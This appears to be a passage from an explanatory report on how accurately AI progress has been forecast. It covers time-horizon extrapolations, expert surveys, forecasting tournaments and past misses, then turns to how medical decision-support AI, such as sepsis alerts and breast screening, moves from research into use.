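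A single projection can involve many such choices. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates METR's 80% horizons to the end of 2030. It fits a line to only 10 of the 32 models in METR's file, those whose names in the file contain "gpt". Five of the ten are versions of GPT-4. The selection leaves out all the Claude models, as well as GPT-3 and o3, which are also from OpenAI. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles about every seven months. The paper concludes that AI in 2030 will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

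The odd selection of models probably did little harm to the growth rate, since O'Neill and colleagues' fit to all 32 models gives a doubling time of 6.8 months. The starting point matters more, because their line passes well below GPT-5, as a straight line fitted to accelerating data lies below the latest points. Starting from GPT-5's actual time horizon and keeping the doubling time of seven months would make the increase by the end of 2030 about 600-fold instead of 200-fold. With METR's doubling time of 131 days for 50% horizons since 2023, it would be about 34,000-fold.

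Calling a model "200 times more capable" because it can complete tasks 200 times as long is also misleading, especially if some increases in task length are much harder to achieve than others. O'Neill and colleagues note that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. A better projection would repeat the fit with different starting dates, success rates and selections of models, and report the spread of the results.

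### Testing a method on the past

Forecasters can backtest a method instead of waiting years to see whether its predictions come true. They fit it only to data from before a chosen date, use it to predict later results, and measure the error. The method should at least be more accurate than a simple baseline, such as assuming that scores will stay the same.

In METR's data, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) has one of about 60 minutes. A rough projection that assumes exponential growth through these two points has a doubling time of 174 days. It predicts 3 hours for November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4.9 hours, and 4 hours for February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. The first prediction is within the 95% range for Opus 4.5, but the second is below the range for Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*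 describes a real forecast that soon looked too low for similar reasons.

Owen backtested forecasts based on compute in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). He used models that spanned five orders of magnitude of compute and predicted the scores of models with about ten times as much compute as those used for the fit. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks from the wider BIG-Bench collection, which was still much better than chance. Averaging over many tasks cancels some of the errors, which is a good reason to forecast broad scores rather than scores on single tasks.

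If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. The forecast errors Owen reports therefore apply to forecasts less than two years ahead, and only if compute keeps growing as expected.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested six forecasting methods on past results from 38 models on a public leaderboard. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, such as a model's Elo rating, and then converted it into a score. Elo ratings are calculated from people's choices of the better of two chatbots' answers. Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates to predict Elo ratings, and Elo ratings to predict how well agents would do at programming, cybersecurity and machine learning research.

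The backtest offers only limited support for those agent forecasts because it covered scores on ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, while agents have to use tools and correct their mistakes over many steps. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their forecasts could be too low because their method ignored recent gains from giving models more compute to think before answering.

Many analyses use a different check, called cross-validation. METR, for example, left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted a model's results on that family from its results on the others. A curve with the same slope for all models did best. Cross-validation is useful for choosing a curve, but it tests predictions about other tasks at the same date, so a method that passes can still be wrong about next year's results.

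Backtests can also overstate a method's accuracy if the forecaster tries many versions and reports the one that did best. Choosing the method on one period and testing it on a later one avoids this. Even then, a method that did well before 2024 had no reasoning models in its data, so its past errors don't show how accurate it would be after another change like their arrival.

### Do the tasks resemble real work?

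METR's original tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. A two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new employee or contractor who doesn't know the project, so an experienced colleague might need much less. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

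METR replies that time horizons in other fields show similar exponential growth, although at very different levels. If that holds, a forecaster can use the same doubling time for other kinds of work but has to measure the starting level for each separately.

Recent tests show that models with high benchmark scores can still fall short on other kinds of work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's November update, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard for an Epoch AI employee, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

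*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's index are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the internal horizons also doubled every 129 days, they would be 21 to 23 months behind the projection. That would be a large error in a forecast for next year but a moderate one for 2031. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because between June and October OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the projections did.

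Some of the gap may arise because the companies' tasks differ from METR's and because the projections rely on a conversion from the index, as METR had no reliable measurements of the newest models at the time. But a few months of slower growth on real work are a reason not to assume that METR's doubling time applies there. METR's recent doubling time is a reasonable basis for forecasting one or two years ahead on work that a program can check. For work that depends on judgement, it makes more sense to start from tests on that work, such as Hong's, and to repeat them before assuming any growth rate.

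## How accurate have past projections been?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI test scores over the past five years. This is true of both AI researchers and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events in general. Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs, markets and public opinion have overestimated some effects and underestimated others. But the record is short, and some of the best-known forecasts are for dates still decades away.

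### A forecast from 16,625 abstracts

One early forecast came directly from publication trends. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, tracked the words in the abstracts of all the papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category up to 18 November 2018. Hao, then a journalist at MIT Technology Review, found three shifts:

1. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, researchers moved from knowledge-based systems to machine learning. Among the 100 most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" were among those that declined most, while "data", "network" and "performance" were among those that grew most.
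2. From the early 2010s, neural networks pulled ahead of rivals such as support vector machines. The turning point was 2012, when a deep learning system won an image-recognition contest by more than 10 percentage points.
3. In the last few years before the study, a growing share of papers mentioned reinforcement learning.

Hao then looked further back and found that the dominant technique had changed every decade: neural networks in the 1960s, symbolic methods in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks (which reason with probabilities) in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Hao that the 2020s should be no different, so the era of deep learning might soon end.

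The deep learning era hasn't ended so far, since today's language models are still deep networks. Hao, who forecast its end in 2019, gave no date or probability, and the decade has three years left, so the forecast can't strictly be marked wrong. But a funder who acted on it in 2019 would have moved money away from deep learning just before its largest gains.

The regular turnover was weak evidence to begin with. Six decades contain only five changes, and the abstracts went back only to 1993, so most of the pattern came from general history rather than the data. After five changes in five opportunities, the chance of a sixth is 6/7, or 86%, by a standard rule of thumb (Laplace's rule of succession). That estimate assumes the decades were alike, but they weren't. Knowledge-based systems declined because people had to write too many rules by hand, which was slow and expensive. Deep learning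 also became more expensive, but it kept improving with more compute, and its results attracted the money to pay for it.

The field has also become much larger. *The Pulse of AI Research*, a personal web page, reports 105,983 papers in four arXiv categories between January 2025 and March 2026, over six times as many as Hao had from 25 years of a single category.

The turnover Domingos predicted may have happened within deep learning. Transformers replaced older kinds of network in much of the field, so he was arguably right if each kind counts as a separate technique.

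The third shift has held up much better. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists reinforcement learning among the four main drivers of recent progress. Developers combined it with deep learning instead of replacing deep learning with it. Hao's data were therefore a fairly good guide to which methods would grow, but it was a mistake to assume that other methods had to decline.

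### What the authors of the papers expected

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 738 authors from two leading machine learning conferences in 2022 and 2,778 authors from six venues in 2023. They compared the answers with those from a similar 2016 survey. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average curve reached 50%.

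| Survey | Machines outperform people at every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date barely moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nobody can score these dates yet, and Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

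The wording of the questions affected the answers more than a year of AI progress did. Half of the respondents in 2023 estimated how likely a milestone was by certain years, and the other half estimated when its probability would reach certain levels. The first group expected machines to outperform people at every task in 34 years, and the second group expected this in 17.

The 69-year gap between the two columns in 2023 is even stranger, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. They told respondents to both questions to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so slow adoption can't explain the gap unless people ignored the instruction. The occupation question also came after questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and whichever job the respondent thought would be among the last to be automated, and thinking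 about the hardest cases may have led respondents to give later dates.

Low response rates are another weakness of such surveys. Grace and colleagues mention a 2019 survey by Zhang and others in which 524 of the 2,652 authors contacted took part. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, most groups responded at similar rates, but within each group, people with strong views about AI may still have been more likely to answer.

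Shorter-term milestones allow a partial check. Respondents in later surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, which suggests the 2016 respondents were too optimistic about most of them. The dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople also moved later, while the date for AI researchers moved earlier. But between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier, though the average shift was only a year.

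The 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch or fine-tune a language model by itself. Both probably came early, since the best models of 2026 could finish software tasks that take a person about a work week.

The largest miss is probably in mathematics. Todd reports a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years before that estimate.

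### Contests with scores

Tournaments give a better picture of accuracy because the forecasters commit to probabilities on questions that resolve soon. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt set up one of the first for AI in August 2021. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best system at the time scored 6.9%.

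*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected a record of 12.7% on MATH by June 2022. The actual record was 50.3%, a score they had not expected until 2025. They also predicted 57% on MMLU, where the record was about 68%, and were slightly too low on a video test. On the fourth benchmark, which measures how well image recognition withstands deliberate tampering, progress was somewhat slower than they expected.

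The forecast of 12.7% for MATH was famously too low, but only because Minerva's developers published its record score on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high if they had published a day later. A single date is a poor test of a forecast when progress comes in jumps. But a separate group of forecasters, whom Steinhardt paid about $2,500, had given only a one-in-four chance of a score above 50% by 2026, so forecasters did underestimate progress.

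Some forecasters did better in the second year. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the record on the MATH benchmark was 69.6% in June 2023, close to the middle of Steinhardt's forecast from a year earlier. Steinhardt ranks that forecast level with the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus and ahead of AI experts and superforecasters in another tournament, and puts Hypermind last. The ranking uses only two benchmarks, and the other tournament had no questions for 2023, so Steinhardt could judge its forecasts only indirectly.

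That other tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear war. By 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
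|---|---:|---:|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four events were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. The forecasters also expected far too much progress in green hydrogen and in machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

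The superforecasters erred partly because their information was out of date. In the first round, their 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only slightly above the score Minerva had just reached. The AI experts may have done better partly because they had heard about Minerva.

### The expert panel and the 2025 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute has since run a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports early results in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If that chance was spread evenly over the period, it implies about a 6% chance by September 2026, when OpenAI announced its solution.

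The panel's benchmark forecasts have also been too low. Todd, a member, predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd's above-average forecast was 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, three quarters of the superforecasters had predicted less than 60% on this benchmark's hard problems even for 2030.

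A survey that resolved at the end of 2025 had much better results. The website AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the medians with the outcomes:

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
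| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the starting scores soon went out of date because OpenAI's o3 raised the record to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath around the time the survey began. Those two forecasts were easier for anyone who knew about o3's results.

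AI Digest recruited these forecasters mostly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Perhaps they did well simply because they expected fast progress in a year when progress was fast. Within the group, however, those who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to beliefs about long-term risk. A forecaster's accuracy on benchmarks a year ahead is therefore little help in deciding whether to trust their forecast for 2040.

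### Scores that start near zero

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how little time a forecaster may have. It tests whether a system can work out how unfamiliar environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

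Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many academic disciplines, took longer. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues described the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That model could use tools, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

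A new benchmark with a score near zero has no trend to extrapolate, so fitting a curve wouldn't have helped in March 2026. A reader of Steinhardt's first report suggested looking instead at how quickly scores had risen on earlier benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, for example, the record went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who took that approach would at least have given a substantial probability to a large rise on MATH or ARC-AGI-3.

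The exact rules of a question also matter. On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of setup changed the score by 30 percentage points. On MATH, GPT-4 reached 84.3% when it could run code, but Steinhardt's question ruled out calculators, so the official record was much lower. Two forecasters with the same view of the technology could differ by 15 or 30 points because they assumed different test conditions.

### Trend lines against judgement

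The 2022 tournament compared human forecasters with two simple formulas on the same questions. One assumed no change and the other extended the current trend. Individual forecasters, whether experts or superforecasters, didn't beat either formula. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it didn't beat the formula that extended the trend.

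This comparison covers all 38 questions and makes the formulas look better than they are, because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have been a very poor way to forecast AI benchmarks.

METR's time horizons allow a more relevant comparison. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The record at the time of the survey was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Extending METR's trend since 2023, with a doubling time of 129 days, would have given 5.9 hours, though this is only a rough guide because METR measured that doubling time on 50% horizons. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published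 a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos.

The experts' median implies a doubling time of about 216 days, which is slower than even METR's trend since 2019. The experts seem to have expected recent progress to slow down, or to have given too much weight to older data. Todd describes making the second mistake in early 2025. It was unclear then whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd chose numbers halfway between the two trends.

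The panel's median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Starting from 3.1 hours in April 2026, even METR's slower trend would reach eight hours in early 2027.

One weakness of extrapolation is that the result can depend on a single data point. At the end of 2024, the record on FrontierMath was 2% before o3 and 24% just after it. A year later it was 40.7%. A straight line in log-odds through 2% and 40.7% reaches 89% in September 2026, while a line through 24% and 40.7% reaches 54%. The actual score was 94%. A forecaster would have had no strong reason to start from 2%, and the 24% score looks more up to date.

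A sensible default when forecasting the next year or two is to extend the recent trend and depart from it only for a specific reason, such as a known limit on compute or a benchmark with many faulty questions. A vague feeling that progress must slow down has been a bad reason so far. Taking the median of several independent forecasts also helps, though it can't correct an error they all share.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

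Some of the best-known forecasts expected too much. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. The anonymous website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) treats 2021 as the deadline and marks the forecast as missed. Forecasts about driving also seem to have expected too much, since respondents in the later author surveys pushed back the date for automating truck driving.

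The same site also marks as missed the forecasts that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 (made by Anthropic's Dario Amodei), that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and that AI agents would join the workforce. Only one of the site's five settled forecasts came true. But the site collects the most attention-grabbing public predictions, so its results don't show how forecasters perform in general. Some misses were also fairly close. Claude was later writing 80% of Anthropic's own code, although one AI company is hardly typical. Todd advises assuming that whatever company leaders expect in six months will take six to eighteen.

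*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, allows a more careful test because it contains many numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in February that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, twelve months of the scenario take about eighteen months. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%. The scenario predicted, for example, that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey also overestimated scores on that benchmark, partly because they expected it to saturate quickly.

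Even this verdict may change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in November that the speedup of research from AI at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The calculation is a weak reason for such a large change because it relies on METR's rough estimate for a single company.

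The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review of the field, makes predictions for the following twelve months and grades them. Its *Predictions* lists 57 graded predictions, of which 30 were hits, 8 were partly right and 19 were misses. Many of the misses were about timing, and a one-year deadline makes it easy to mistake an early prediction for a wrong one. For example, a 2023 prediction that a developer would spend over $1 billion on training a single model failed within the year but later came true.

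Counting each partial success as half gives an accuracy of 60%, but it is hard to tell whether that is good, because without stated probabilities an easy prediction counts as much as a bold one. In the latest round, the *State of AI Report* counted as correct its prediction that a Chinese laboratory would take the lead on a major leaderboard. The model Kimi K3 did so in July 2026, though the report adds that it led on one task leaderboard, not overall.

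### Errors about effects in the world

Errors have been less consistent in forecasts of AI's effects than in forecasts of test scores. Revenue grew much faster than almost anyone expected. Respondents to the AI Digest survey often assumed that it would double or triple in 2025, but it grew about 4.8-fold. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

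The median forecast for public concern about AI in 2025 was about three times too high. Some respondents had expected job losses to make AI a leading political worry within the year. Most of the panel's forecasters did not expect large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. Their median forecast was that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, slightly below the actual figure of 5.7%.

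Risk assessments fall somewhere between test scores and real-world effects. The AI Digest forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and OpenAI did. Many had reasoned that a model would struggle to invent a new threat, but OpenAI's definition of high risk also covered giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. The forecasters underestimated how soon models would be able to do that.

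Knowing the benchmark scores in advance would not have prevented most of these errors. Someone who correctly predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath would still have had to guess how much companies would pay for AI and how much voters would care about it. The forecasts about radiologists are a clearer example, because a hospital can use a program that reads scans well and still need radiologists.

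Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate. Nearly every new model gets benchmark scores, while figures on use are often rare and late. The AI Futures Project and AI Digest have repeated their survey for 2026, and *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* again includes questions on revenue and public opinion, as well as on how much AI speeds up work. Once those questions resolve, readers can check whether the forecasters corrected for last year's mistakes or overcorrected.

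## Does growth in decision-support research predict use?

Medicine is a good field for checking whether growth in research on decision-support systems leads to growth in their use, because papers, trials, approvals and use can each be counted. A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. All four counts have risen quickly, but they are only loosely connected. For example, most of the AI devices that American regulators have authorised work with medical images, while the AI tools that American doctors use most work with text.

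### From written rules to language models

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, one of the first decision-support systems, to recommend antibiotics for severe infections. They wrote specialists' knowledge as several hundred if-then rules. A rule might treat a bacterium's shape and its reaction to a stain as moderately strong evidence that it belonged to a certain group. The program asked the doctor questions, combined the evidence from the rules that applied, and proposed drugs that would cover the likely bacteria. In a blind comparison in 1979, specialists rated its recommendations at least as highly as those of Stanford's experts. Yet doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. They would have had to answer its questions at a separate terminal, and nobody had settled who would be responsible for a mistake.

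Later systems learn from data. A risk score uses weights that a program fitted to thousands of past patient records. An image reader is usually a deep network trained on scans with known diagnoses, and it marks suspicious areas on new scans. A language model can answer a doctor's questions or suggest diagnoses from a description of the case.

Suppose a hospital patient's temperature and pulse rise overnight. Every 15 minutes, a program recalculates the patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it alerts the doctor if the risk passes a threshold. The doctor can order tests and antibiotics, examine the patient and decide to wait, dismiss the alert because treatment has already begun, or never open it. An accurate alert helps the patient only if it leads someone to act sooner than they otherwise would have.

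### Papers, trials, devices and patients

The table follows medical AI from papers to use. Stanford HAI counts the papers, imaging trials and devices. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* covers claims to Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for Americans over 65. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, covers private insurance. The last row comes from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*.

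| Stage | Earlier | Latest | Growth per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Papers on medical AI | 1,311 (2021) | 5,477 (2025) | 43% |
| Papers reporting prospective trials of imaging AI | 160 (2021) | 536 (2025) | 35% |
| AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 130 (2021) | 258 (2025) | 19% |
| Medicare claims for AI services | 4,135 (2018) | 157,956 (2023) | 107% |
| Privately insured AI services | 335 (2018) | 6,939 (2023) | 83% |
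| Doctors using AI to assist diagnosis | 12% (2024) | 17% (early 2026) | 5 points in total |

The first row covers medical AI in general, not just decision support. Its figure rose by 83% in 2025, probably in part because AI tools made papers easier to write.

A prospective trial follows patients from the start instead of using old records. A randomised trial also assigns them by chance to care with or without the AI, which makes it much better evidence that the AI caused any difference. Counts of randomised trials depend heavily on what reviewers include. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, a 2024 review by Han, Acosta and colleagues, found 86. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, includes only 54, although it covers trials up to 2025. Registries give a clearer trend. *Beyond the Growth*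 reports an average of 10 newly registered AI trials a year from 2017 to 2019 and 96 a year from 2020 to 2024. In Han and colleagues' review, 81% of the trials had positive main results, which may be partly because some failed trials were never published.

The insurance claims grew fastest because they started from almost nothing. The first billing codes for AI services appeared in 2018, so the claims don't record earlier use. Over six years, 8,272 of the roughly 16 million privately insured adults in Zhang and colleagues' data received AI services, or about one in 1,900. Three quarters of the services were a single test, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan.

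Some of the growth in Medicare claims may have come from research. The number of patients rose from 2,582 in 2018 to 104,769 in 2023, but almost 40,000 of them had a heart test whose billing code took effect in January 2023. Manatt links that test to a trial at the Mayo Clinic. Without those patients, the number would have grown about 25-fold instead of 41-fold.

Claims also miss a lot of use. Zhang and colleagues' list of billing codes covers 11 kinds of AI service, while the FDA has authorised 1,357 devices, and hospitals can use an AI tool without billing for it separately, for example if it comes with a scanner. Claims don't measure income either, since Medicare paid only about a third of radiologists' claims for AI software between 2018 and 2023, according to AuntMinnie's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*.

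The survey covers more kinds of use but relies on doctors' own reports. The American Medical Association says it shows that over 80% of doctors use AI, but the exact figure, 81%, includes the 9% of respondents who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The share with at least one definite use was 72%, up from 48% in 2024, and even that would include a doctor who uses AI only for translation.

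### How much lag, and how much loss?

In Stanford HAI's data, growth in prospective imaging trials did not come before growth in device authorisations, so a count of trials would have been no use as a leading indicator of authorisations. Papers on these trials reached a tenth of their 2025 level in 2019 and half of it in 2023. Authorisations reached the same fractions of their own 2025 level in 2017 and 2021, two years earlier each time. The lead may be smaller, because Stanford HAI's text gives 258 as the number of authorisations through September 2025. If the full year's total was a third higher, authorisations reached a tenth of it one year before the trial papers reached theirs, and both reached half in the same year.

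The reason is that nearly all AI devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which usually doesn't require a new clinical trial. The company instead shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices that the FDA had authorised by 2023 and found that about half had details of a study in their FDA documents and six had a randomised trial.

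Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, tried to measure the loss directly by searching for trials of every AI device on the FDA's list in December 2025. Only 34 devices had a registered trial, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and 3 had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as survival or stroke.

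The true numbers are probably higher. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in the FDA's own summaries, so they would tend to miss trials that began after authorisation. They found trials for only three radiology devices, which seems too few given the 536 papers on prospective imaging trials in 2025 alone. Many of those papers may concern prototypes or products sold elsewhere, but surely not nearly all of them. We can be more confident that few trials measure patients' health, since 28 of the 34 trials measured accuracy or other indirect outcomes.

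The lag from approval to payment is easier to measure for single products. The FDA authorised the first AI system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist in April 2018, and the billing code for such tests took effect in January 2021, nearly three years later. One product is too few for a general estimate.

There isn't enough data to make an estimate for the other stages. Nobody has matched papers to the devices that came from them, so we can't calculate what share of research reaches the market. There is also no public count of how many hospitals use each authorised device.

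### A sepsis model that spread before outsiders tested it

Some systems skip most of these stages. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to more than half of American hospitals, released a sepsis risk score in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals turned it on. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the score against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

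The model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It raised alerts for 18% of all patients but still missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors had already begun treating many of the sepsis patients it identified. It flagged just 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, which is one useful warning for every 38 of the 6,971 patients flagged.

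Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explains why the two AUCs differ in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to the moment a doctor intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the cases doctors recognised, at the time they recognised them. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a doctor had intervened. Both AUCs were calculated correctly, but only Michigan's measured how well the model identified sepsis before a doctor acted, which is what a hospital would want to know.

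Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the old version at all four. But when the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. At Michigan these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases, and if they count as misses, the model caught 42% of cases rather than 60%.

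By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. That was four years after the Michigan study and three years after a better model became available. The original had spread quickly because it came with software that hospitals already owned, but hospitals were slow to drop it in response to the evidence against it.

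Other sepsis systems look more promising. Stanford HAI describes one from Johns Hopkins, now in 13 Cleveland Clinic hospitals, with a reported 19% relative reduction in sepsis deaths. It also describes one at UC San Diego with a reported 17% reduction. Neither figure comes from a randomised trial, so other improvements in care could explain part of each reduction.

### Breast screening

The best evidence for a decision-support system in practice probably comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, an AI system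 decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them look for cancers.

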